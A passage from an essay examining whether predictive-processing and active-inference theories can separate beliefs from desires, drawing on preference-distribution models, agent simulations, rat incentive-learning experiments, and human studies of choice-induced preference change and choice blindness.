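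Another reply is that leaving the room increases error now but reduces it later, because exploring improves the agent's model. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimising error over the long term naturally produces curiosity. This explains a good deal of exploration, but not why people reread a poem they know by heart, or why a dying patient takes a trip they have always wanted to take, when they have little time left to use better predictions.

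### Klein's dilemma

Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) raises a more specific difficulty about how an agent could both act on its values and learn new ones. As Junker and colleagues report the argument, an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist evidence, or the agent could remove the prediction error more easily by predicting that it will not drink. But when the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it has to revise the prediction.

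Conditionalisation cannot distinguish these situations correctly. If ordinary evidence could revise the prediction, a long time without water would be evidence that the agent does not drink when thirsty, and the agent would lose its motivation to drink when it most needed it. The prediction could include exceptions, such as "unless the water is contaminated", but Sun and Firestone point out that these would also have to cover religious fasts and hunger strikes, and that nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. With enough exceptions, the prediction would describe what people do without explaining it.

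Humeans avoid this problem because they hold that an agent can change its desire for the water without changing its other beliefs. Klein builds on Lewis's remark that "Any values can go with any credences".

The example is weaker than it looks, however, because it concerns an instrumental value. The thirsty agent stopped wanting to drink when its water tested positive, but its utilities stayed the same. A predictive theorist could design an agent that holds firmly to the prediction that it will be healthy and not thirsty, treats its beliefs about the water as ordinary, revisable beliefs, and works out from both whether to predict drinking. Sun and Firestone are right that a prediction like "I won't die of thirst" is too general to settle what an agent should do. To use it, the agent would have to compare the outcomes of different actions, which the mountain car's agent could not do. This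 is a reason to build a more complicated predictive model, but it does not show that no such model could work.

Klein's dilemma has more force when a final value changes. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, direction of fit is "a constant negotiation", and a prediction can shift between being a goal and being a belief as its precision changes. They describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths. Her self-image works as a goal until she discovers that she is not very good at maths, and then she revises it like any other belief.

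People do lose ambitions this way, perhaps often. But this account makes a value depend on the agent's success, and people often go on wanting what they have stopped expecting. A prisoner serving a life sentence may be certain that he will never go home and still want to as much as ever. If his desire is a prediction that he will go home, he must firmly hold a prediction that he is certain is false.

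### Whether one kind of state can do both jobs

Yon and colleagues find a small version of the prisoner's problem in every deliberate movement. Suppose my hand is by my side and I want it to hold a mug. On the predictive account, my brain predicts the feeling of already holding the mug, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is true. A single state cannot represent both where my hand is and where I want it to be. The theory therefore has to assume that the brain reduces the precision of signals from the arm during the movement, so that they don't correct the false prediction. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach for something, and adjust if something unexpectedly disturbs the reach. Klein mentions a related worry, that on a literal reading of the theory we would act because we hallucinate having reached our goal.

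Yon and colleagues think the trouble comes from precision, which is zero-sum in these models because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. The more a prediction works as a desire, the less it can work as a belief that responds to evidence.

They also point to disorders in which people want to do things from which they expect no benefit. People addicted to a drug may expect it to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe will achieve nothing. Separate mechanisms for beliefs and desires would explain both patterns easily.

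Healthy people also expect things they don't want. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who predicts that he will drink too much tonight, so he takes less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If predictions fulfil themselves, his prediction should make him drink more. A person who expects a stock market crash does not try to cause one either.

In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". On his account, desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, some of which can bring about action. Junker and colleagues explain that a desire is a prediction of what the agent would sense if it acted, and that its strength depends on its precision relative to that of other predictions. Predictions can cover different stretches of time, so a long-term prediction of being healthy can exist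 alongside a short-term one of eating cake.

This helps with several of the objections. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that what moves the body is a precise prediction about its position and movement. A forecast of a stock market crash includes no such prediction, so it causes no movement. The mug case is no longer a paradox if one part of the brain predicts the grasp while another keeps track of the hand. A defender could say that the addict's prediction of taking the drug is precise but his prediction of enjoying it is not. The man who expects to drink too much is harder to explain, since lifting a glass is a bodily movement and he does predict it. Sun and Firestone consider the answer that he does not know his own predictions, but think this would make him implausibly ignorant of himself.

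I think these replies show that one kind of state could underlie both believing and desiring, much as one kind of computer memory can hold both a map and a destination. They do not show that a single state can do both jobs at once. In each successful reply, one prediction tracks how things are while another moves the agent, which is the distinction Humeans wanted. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not separate the two roles, and object only to the claim that no level does.

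A theory that uses precision to separate the roles also has to explain what sets the precision. Junker and colleagues point out that if the agent can raise the precision of "I eat the salad" whenever it wants to keep to its diet, the theory still relies on desire. They raise a similar problem about ties. When an agent faces two equally good options and its predictions about them are equally precise, like the donkey between two identical bales of hay, nothing in the model determines which it chooses. A defender could answer that some deeper prior or random noise always breaks the tie, but Junker and colleagues reply that this denies that real ties ever occur.

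Correcting errors may also be too inefficient to be the brain's main way of working. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, imagines opening the front door and seeing an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain must try one guess after another. If the signal contains the full difference between the prediction and the elephant, sending it takes as much capacity as sending a description of the elephant. Klein accepts that predictive models succeed for some tasks, including the control of movement and early stages of vision, but argues that this does not make it likely that the same method accounts for motivation.

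Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive theorists must choose between positing only one kind of state and explaining everything agents do. They think these theorists have already split over this without noticing. Since 2015, many models in the field have kept the outcomes an agent prefers separate from its beliefs about the world, so the agent can learn that its surroundings are disappointing without coming to like them.

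## Models with a separate distribution of preferred outcomes

Models that keep preferences separate from beliefs date from 2015, when *Active inference and epistemic value*, by Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, gave simulated agents a way to plan. The earlier mountain car agent could only correct errors as they arose, while the newer agents compare policies (sequences of actions) by predicting where each would lead.

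### Two matrices for beliefs and one for preferences

The agent receives observations that depend on the state of the world, but it never observes that state directly. It represents its beliefs about its surroundings as two matrices. Matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state, such as the probability that a given square of a maze looks red. Matrix B holds the probability that an action will take the agent from one state to another. The agent can learn both by counting. Each time it steps right from one square and arrives at the next, the matching entry in B grows.

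Its preferences are in C, which gives every outcome a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, modellers raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total:

P_C(o) = exp(C(o)) / Σ exp(C(o′)).

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes an agent's preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward. If success scores 2.2 more than failure, for example, success gets a probability of 0.9 and failure 0.1. Exponentiating and normalizing in this way turns any list of utilities for finitely many outcomes into a preference distribution.

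### Risk and ambiguity

For each policy π, the agent uses A and B to predict how likely each observation is, written Q(o | π). It then calculates the policy's expected free energy:

G(π) = Σ Q(o | π) × ln [Q(o | π) / P_C(o)] + ambiguity.

The sum, called the risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Ambiguity is the agent's average uncertainty about what it would observe even if it knew the state, for example because a gauge is unreliable. Some versions also favor policies that would teach the agent more about A or B. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−γG), so a larger γ makes it more likely to choose the policy with the lowest G.

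Suppose C gives success 0.9 and failure 0.1. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a risk of

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444.

A policy that succeeds 20% of the time has a much higher risk, 1.363. But a policy that is certain to succeed has a risk of ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105, more than twice that of the policy that succeeds 80% of the time. A policy that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has the lowest possible risk, zero.

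An agent that maximised expected utility would never rank the policies this way. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, give a formula that shows where the difference comes from. Apart from a constant,

−G(π) = expected utility + information gain,

where the utilities are the scores in C, and the information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to tell it about the state. The same split works for risk, which is the uncertainty about the outcome subtracted from the expected cost:

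| Chance of success | Expected value of ln P_C | Uncertainty about the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.1054 | 0 | 0.1054 |
| 80% | −0.5448 | 0.5004 | 0.0444 |
| 20% | −1.8631 | 0.5004 | 1.3627 |

Whether the agent passes up certain success depends on why the other policy sometimes fails. If the failures are random and give no information about the state, the ambiguity is 0.5004. This cancels the credit for uncertainty, and the agent favours certain success, as an expected utility maximiser would. If each outcome reveals which state the agent has reached, the ambiguity is zero and the agent slightly favours the policy that might fail. With γ = 1 and only these two policies, it would choose the less reliable one 52% of the time.

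Under I. J. Good's theorem, an agent has reason to seek free evidence only because it might improve a later decision. An agent that minimizes G would give up some success for information it will never use. In effect, the formula for G includes learning about the state as a final value, though C does not. For example, in *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) placed an agent with no preferences on a small frozen lake with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. It ended up at the Frisbee half the time and in the hole half the time, because finding either revealed where both were.

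The units of value also matter here, whereas in expected utility theory, doubling all of an agent's utilities changes nothing. If we double the scores in C, the probability of success goes from 0.9 to 0.988, certain success has a risk of 0.012, and the 80% policy has a risk of 0.391. This reverses the order of the two policies, because the agent now cares more about success relative to information. When preferences are strong, matching a distribution is therefore nearly the same as maximising utility. Sajid and colleagues gave finding the Frisbee a score of 4 and falling into the hole a score of −4, which makes the first about 3,000 times as probable as the second. When they expressed the same goals as preferences for one agent and as rewards for a Bayesian reinforcement learner, which learns to maximise a reward signal, the two scored 99.5 and 99.8 out of 100 respectively. Agents of both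 kinds that had only an aversion to the hole knew it was on one of two squares, so they avoided both and wandered about until time ran out.

### An agent that prefers red in a blue world

Junker and colleagues argue that C works as a desire. They imagine an agent whose surroundings might be red or blue, and whose C makes seeing red a preferred outcome and seeing blue an undesirable one. The agent finds blue wherever it goes and correctly learns that it lives in a blue world. A comes to predict blue everywhere, but C does not change, so the agent still prefers red.

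If C gives red a probability of 0.9, every policy has a risk of ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30, so the agent has no reason to choose one policy over another. If it learned of a red patch, it would go there. The prisoner who still wants to go home, but is sure he never will, is in much the same position.

The argument is that C has a desire's direction of fit in these models because the agent uses it as the standard for choosing policies, and it stays the same when the agent's beliefs about its surroundings change. Junker and colleagues use "desire" broadly, for any attitude in favour of something, so C could contain a craving for food or a judgement that an act is morally right. Their argument therefore supports the Humean claim that action needs something besides beliefs about the world, but it doesn't show that reason can't influence what goes into C.

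Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston, who are leading figures in the field, describe the same equations in the opposite way. They write in their 2022 textbook, in a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, that expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. A preference for a course of action then becomes a belief about what the agent will do. "This replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief," they write, and they grant that this looks strange to anyone trained in Bayesian statistics, where believing something does not make it valuable. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* also describes goals and preferences as encoded in prior beliefs.

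Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" is a technical term for any probability distribution over a set of states. How the rest of the system uses such a distribution determines whether it should fit the world or the world should fit it. This seems right. The agent in the blue world does believe that it will tend to choose policies with low expected free energy, but it needs C to work out which policies those are. If C were an ordinary belief that the agent will see red, it would contradict A, and the evidence would have overturned it long ago.

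A defender can say instead that C describes what this kind of creature normally observes. But then seeing blue all its life would be evidence that the agent is some other kind of creature, and most of these models have no equation that lets the agent draw that conclusion.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, try to reconcile the two descriptions. They argue that some terms in the formula for expected free energy do what desires do, even though none is called a desire. The theory would then be compatible with everyday psychology, which explains action by beliefs, desires and intentions. If they are right, much of the dispute is about words. Learning changes A and B but not C, whether or not C is called a belief.

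A separate C can still affect what an agent comes to believe. In a simulation by Grimbly and colleagues, an agent on a six-by-six grid had to eat, drink and breathe, and it lost oxygen whenever it entered the water to drink. With fixed preferences and equally reliable signals from its body, it survived for an average of 56% of each 120-step episode. In one variation, C favoured food or water more strongly the hungrier or thirstier the agent believed it was. Survival rose to 67%, although the uncertainty range included no improvement. Making the signal about the agent's most urgent need more reliable instead raised survival to 83%, and the two changes together raised it to 94%. In a further run on 72 new layouts, each change helped on average.

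The equation by which this agent learned to read its bodily signals does not include C, the distribution of preferred outcomes. But preferences still affected which evidence the agents encountered. Agents whose preferences shifted with their needs spent less time in dangerous conditions, so they learned about a narrower range of hunger and thirst. These shifting preferences are also less of an exception to the rule about C than they seem. The agent's preference for water changes with its beliefs about its thirst, as an instrumental value should, and the researchers wrote the rule that connects the two.

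### Preferences learned by counting

Modellers can let the agent learn C too. Sajid and colleagues did this on the frozen lake, with the same kind of counting that agents use to learn A and B. Each outcome started with a count of 1, and the count went up whenever the agent met that outcome. An outcome's share of the total then became its preferred probability. Suppose an agent has fallen into the hole eight times and found the Frisbee once, with a third possible outcome that it has not yet met. Its preferences are

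hole: (1 + 8) / (3 + 9) = 0.75, Frisbee: (1 + 1) / 12 = 0.17, and the third outcome: 1/12 = 0.08.

Some of Sajid and colleagues' agents fell into the hole early on. Because they couldn't get out, they kept observing themselves in it and came to prefer it. Others happened on the Frisbee and came to seek it. One version of the agent, which also had to learn how its surroundings worked, explored at first but was going straight to the hole after five trials. Sajid and colleagues phrase the agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They do not consider this a failure, because in their view an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up.

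In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tried the method on larger lakes and in a three-dimensional room that the agent saw as pixels. The room had coloured floor tiles and grey walls. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started beside one tended to stay there. On the lakes, where neutral tiles covered most of the map, the agents' preferences shifted towards those tiles.

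How far the agents explored depended on how often the map changed. On a fixed map, they settled into a small area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored furthest, because they kept meeting new states and never became sure of what they preferred. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and went directly to one of two favourite places. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who removes rewards gives up the one clear way to control what the agent pursues. They advise against using the method for several purposes, including autonomous vehicles.

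Junker and colleagues find this account of learning a value deeply unsatisfactory. They move the agent to an Italian village with one restaurant, where it orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it starts to favour spaghetti. Each plate adds to the tally, and the agent happily eats spaghetti for the rest of its life. The tally records what the agent has eaten but not how it tasted. A person, by contrast, can tell from one bite that a dish is bad, may tire of a dish eaten every night, and needs no practice to dislike pain.

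Habits may well form in something like this way, but the agent would use the same counts to learn what to expect. If an agent used this rule for a coin that landed heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, it would expect heads with a probability of 0.70 and prefer heads to the same degree. Its predictions would match its preferences, so its risk would be zero whatever the coin's long-run frequency of heads. The agent in the blue world would likewise come to prefer blue, and the prisoner his cell.

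So a theorist who updates C as if it were a belief loses the separation that made the red-preferring agent possible, and faces Klein's dilemma again. Keeping C separate requires some other rule for changing it. Junker and colleagues suggest using one from reinforcement learning, and they see no obstacle except the wish to explain the whole mind by prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

The simulations show that evidence can change what an agent pursues for its own sake, but not that it gives the agent a reason to pursue it. Falling into a hole eight times is good evidence that there is a hole nearby, but it supports the claim that holes are worth seeking only if we assume that whatever happens often is worth having. The designers built that assumption into the rule.

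### Four ways to specify a goal

Most modellers write the distribution of preferred outcomes, C, themselves. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how C should be written, and compare four ways of writing it. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right in four moves, without knowing beforehand what their actions did. Six of the 256 possible policies succeed.

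A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one square. A soft goal spreads it out, with more for squares nearer the target. Either kind can apply only to the final square, or the designer can set a different intermediate goal for each step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes:

| Goal | Intermediate goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | Every agent succeeded in every episode from the 8th onwards |
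| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn, with some failures even after the 17th episode |
| Soft | No | Success fell sharply around the 50th episode, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes |
| Hard | No | Similar, with a milder fall but slightly fewer successes overall |

Agents without intermediate goals spent 15% of their time on the target square when their goal was soft and 14.2% when it was hard. The maximum possible was 20%, because even the shortest route reaches the square on the last of five time steps.

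Torresan and colleagues' agents at times rated policies that fail above policies that succeed, partly because they were matching a distribution. Suppose the preferred distribution C gives the target 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01, at every step. A policy that the agent knows will succeed passes through three ordinary squares, at a risk of ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.61 each, and then reaches the target at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.90. If another policy is so unfamiliar that the agent thinks it equally likely to be on any of the nine squares at each step, its risk is only 1.91 per step, or 7.62 over the four steps, so the agent prefers it. An agent that maximised expected utility, with ln C as the utility, would choose correctly, because the unfamiliar policy would score -16.41 and the successful one -13.90.

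Two things limited the damage. The agents gave unfamiliar policies a separate penalty for explaining their observations poorly. They also scored each possible next move by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it, instead of just following the most probable policy, and the six good policies together usually outweighed the bad ones.

The agents with only a final goal learned more about their surroundings. They discovered all six successful routes, whereas the agents with hard intermediate goals found one and kept to it. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the first group might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this. Specifying every step makes an agent succeed reliably, but the agent learns little about the alternatives.

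### What a prior explains about a value

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Engineers who use these models do just that. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), the designers wanted a beam to bend as much as possible, so they scored the possible strengths of the sensor signal 0, 1, 2 and so on, from weakest to strongest. This made each level about 2.7 times as probable in the preference distribution as the one below it. They gave every value of another type of observation the same score because they wanted it only for information.

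Calling C a prior explains how an animal can have preferences before it has learned anything, and how they can guide it in places that neither it nor its ancestors have seen, since A and B supply the facts. It also explains why preferences and curiosity share one scale, so the agent needs no separate rule for when to explore. But C differs from an ordinary prior. Tosses can correct a prior about a coin, whereas the standard models give the agent no equation for revising C. C also contains the utilities, which even the complete class theorem keeps separate from the prior, a set of weights on states of the world.

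Defenders of active inference object in *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* that utility functions explain the origin of preferences only circularly, because theorists define the best behaviour by what it obtains and then define value by what the best behaviour pursues. The objection is fair against anyone who offers a utility function as an account of where values come from, but it also applies to C. Junker and colleagues report that the 2015 proposal defined preferred outcomes as those the agent expects, before any evidence, to bring about by its behaviour. But the agent brings about those outcomes because C favours them.

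To escape the circle, a theorist has to explain where those particular numbers in C came from. Evolution is the obvious candidate for hunger and thirst. Friston's more ambitious suggestion is the free energy principle, according to which anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to predict its surroundings and minimise free energy. He and some others infer that goals and desires don't really exist. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. If it describes a mechanism that every lasting system must contain, and that mechanism excludes desires, the inference might be sound. If it means only that we can describe any such system as though it minimised free energy, it applies to rocks and drops of oil as well as people, and does not constrain what is inside them. The second reading is easier to defend, but under it the principle does not determine whether a creature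 should prefer red or blue.

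## Experiments on how inborn and learned values change

In standard active inference models, evidence changes an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Animals and people, however, do change what they want, and psychologists can produce some of these changes in the laboratory.

### A cue for salt that became attractive at once

Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but they like it when their bodies are short of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats need to taste the water while short of salt to discover this. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The lever only signalled the salt water, and pressing it had no effect. Another lever signalled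 sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

The experimenters then gave the rats injections that produce a strong appetite for salt, which the animals had never had before. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers. They did not taste the salt water again until later that day, and this time they mostly licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something sweet. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less drawn to the salt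 lever, although they had not tasted such salty water in the meantime.

The rats could go on believing that the lever meant salt while their response to the prospect of salt reversed. Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a formula, in which the pull of a cue is

learned value + log κ + discounted value of what comes next,

where κ represents the current state of the body and brain, and equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue. Suppose the learned value is −2 and nothing that comes later matters. If κ rises from 1 to 20, the pull goes from −2 to about 1. But κ has to rise for the salt lever alone, since the same increase would have made the other levers more attractive too. The formula therefore needs a separate account of why a shortage of salt makes salt, in particular, appealing. Counting past outcomes, as some simulated agents do to learn their preferences,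 would not produce such a sudden reversal.

The rats' bodily state seems to have changed what they wanted without any reasoning, and the obvious explanation is that evolution linked that state to wanting salt. The alternative is that the rats had always wanted a healthy salt balance and worked out how to restore it, as a thirsty agent works out whether to drink. That seems less likely, because they would have needed to believe that salt helps with this bodily state, and they had apparently had no chance to form that belief.

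The experiment used only twelve rats, but earlier experiments support its result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes salt-deficient rats that sought out a sour or bitter drink experimenters had once mixed with salt, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt while deficient. It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond salt. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt may be the only food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on its bodily state.

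The rats' history is also hard to control completely. Byrnes points out in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating faintly salty feed, and could have generalised from that. He does not think this is the most likely explanation.

An inborn value, such as the appetite for salt, can change with experience. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave rats only strong salt water to drink for 24 hours, and their appetite for salt was weaker afterwards. A day of dehydration or of very salty food did not have this effect.

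Salt keeps a salt-deficient rat alive, which explains why evolution would favour an appetite for it. This benefit justifies the appetite only if the rat's survival is worth wanting, which the experiment could not test.

### Learning what a food is worth by tasting it

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found what looks like the opposite result. In a typical experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food or drink, and the experimenters then change how hungry or thirsty the rats are. During the test, the lever produces nothing, so the rats have to rely on what they already know.

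*Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he then made some of them hungry, they pressed more than the well-fed rats only if they had previously eaten the food while hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn how much the food is worth to it in each bodily state.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes a similar experiment with thirst. Thirty-two rats tasted a flavoured drink, half of them while thirsty and half while not. All were thirsty when they learned to press a lever for this drink. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The table gives each group's presses in the test as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

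| When the rats first tasted the drink | At the test | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Among the rats that were no longer thirsty, only those that had already tried the drink when not thirsty pressed the lever less. The others kept pressing, though they had little use for the drink. With eight rats in each group, the 107% did not differ reliably from the figures for the thirsty rats. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty rats did.

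A further experiment ruled out the possibility that these rats had simply become less active. Lopez and colleagues trained 36 rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. After the rats had drunk their fill of water, they cut back mainly on the action that had produced the drink they had tasted while not thirsty.

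The finding has held up well. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated it with hunger, although the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received. Burton and Balleine (2022) write in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that rats also need direct experience to revalue warmth and sex after their state changes. *On the origin of the reward function*, a December 2025 review, still treats learning as central to how animals know when a particular outcome is desirable.

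Byrnes recounts an apparent failure to replicate in which another team used weaker sugar water, and thirsty rats worked harder for it without having tasted it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried the weaker solution. They suggested that it tasted much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so the rats had already learned what they needed to.

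### Why the two results need not conflict

The salt-deficient rats behaved as if they knew that salt would now be good, but the thirsty rats didn't behave as if they knew that strong sugar water would be good. Burton and Balleine explain the difference by separating responses to cues from actions aimed at a goal. On their account, a cue such as the salt lever connects directly to brain states like hunger or salt appetite, so the rat's response to the cue changes as soon as those states do. When a rat presses a lever to get food, it relies on a stored value for the food, learned from the emotion it felt while eating it. That value stays the same until the rat eats the food again in its new state. They add that discontinuities like this one make attempts to describe all behaviour in a common language, as active inference does, "so unconvincing".

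Some of the best evidence for separate systems comes from comparing two actions by the same animal. In Balleine's experiments, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to reach food. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. An observer would therefore draw opposite conclusions about how much the rats valued food from the lever and the flap.

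Byrnes describes another experiment, which Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983. In simplified form, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water without doing anything, while the other group pressed for plain water and got salt water without doing anything. When the experimenters made the rats deficient in salt, both groups pressed more than they otherwise would have, and equally often. Their appetite seems to have energised them in a place they associated with salt, without directing them to the action that had produced it. Drug studies also point to separate systems. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found, in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from boosting rats' efforts to get a reward but left incentive learning intact.

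Byrnes thinks that timing may matter more than the distinction between cues and actions. The salt lever signalled a taste that was seconds away, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food still has to walk over and open the flap. He proposes that the brain makes specific predictions, such as "salt is about to arrive", which innate circuits can check against the body's needs. He suggests that these predictions fade quickly the further ahead the event is, while a general prediction of how well things are going reaches further but has to be learned from experience. He allows that salt and sugar water may also simply differ.

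Dickinson had an experience of this kind on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt nothing unusual until he was close enough to see the fruit. Then he began to feel nauseous, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had already learned to find watermelon disgusting, but he didn't know this when he set out to buy it.

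Some theories of reward would treat that mouthful as evidence about what he valued. A Humean can say instead that he had always wanted to avoid nausea and had discovered that watermelon now caused it. On either description, his new aversion rested on an error, because the wine, not the watermelon, had made him ill. Experience can therefore give an animal a new value, or reveal one, without making that value sensible.

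### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. They typically rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call the resulting gap between the two ratings "spreading". The best-known explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something they liked and adjust their preferences to relieve this discomfort, which is called cognitive dissonance. Another is that people infer what they like from their own behavior.

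For about fifty years few people noticed that the design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed this out in 2010. Suppose someone's liking for poster A is always 6 and their liking for poster B is always 5, but their ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next. On the first occasion they happen to rate both at 5.5. Because they really do like A more, they will probably choose it. If their second ratings are accurate, A rises by 0.5 and B falls by 0.5, which gives a spread of 1. If they choose B, the spread is −1. If they choose A 80% of the time, the average spread is

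0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6,

although they have liked each poster exactly as much throughout. Their choice simply revealed something that the first ratings had missed.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, produced the same false effect in simulations. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, discussing replies to Chen and Risen, notes that the size of the problem depends on how well choices reflect preferences. For example, someone who chose at random would show an average spreading of zero. Chen and Risen's mathematical argument also claimed too much, because fixed preferences do not always produce positive spreading. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* corrects their theorem but still concludes that the original design is unsound, because a good test should show no change when preferences have not changed.

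Researchers have tried two main corrections. One adds a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. Any spreading in this group must come from noise, so only the extra spreading in the ordinary group counts as an effect of choice. The other uses a "blind" choice, in which people think they are choosing but the experimenter has already decided what they will get. This choice cannot reveal an existing preference, but people still came to prefer what they believed they had chosen. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of studies that avoid the flaw and concluded that the effect is real.

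The cause of this effect is less clear. Lee and Holyoak (2024) suggest that people refine their estimates of how much they value each option while they are deciding. A person who looks at two posters more carefully than before may notice something they like about one. They would then be discovering their own values, and the act of choosing would not have changed them. This could explain much of the ordinary effect, but not the effect of a blind choice, where people cannot really compare the options.

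A related experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion, has cast doubt on the dissonance explanation. According to the theory, they should change their opinion more if they felt free to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who had a choice about arguing for higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitude than students who did not. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the data using how free the participants said they had felt, and found that this did matter. That evidence is weaker because the experimenters did not randomly assign people to feel free,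 and those who felt free may have differed in other ways.

Whatever the cause, these experiments make it harder to infer values from choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic observe in *Does choice change preferences* that economists rely on inferring preferences from choices and using them to predict further choices. If choosing changes preferences, measuring them this way alters them. However, the experiments mostly involve near-ties between things like posters or snacks, so they provide little evidence about whether a person could come to value cruelty by choosing it once. They also don't justify the values they produce. When a blind choice makes someone prefer one option, the preference has a cause, but the experimenter's decision is no reason to think that option is better.

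### Defending answers one never gave

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them why they had chosen it. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps. They often explained what they liked about the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

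They then tested it on attitudes that people care about more. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* used a survey that secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) altered voters' answers to favor the opposing political camp, then asked the voters to explain their views. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some changed their voting intentions. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they did not report anything wrong.

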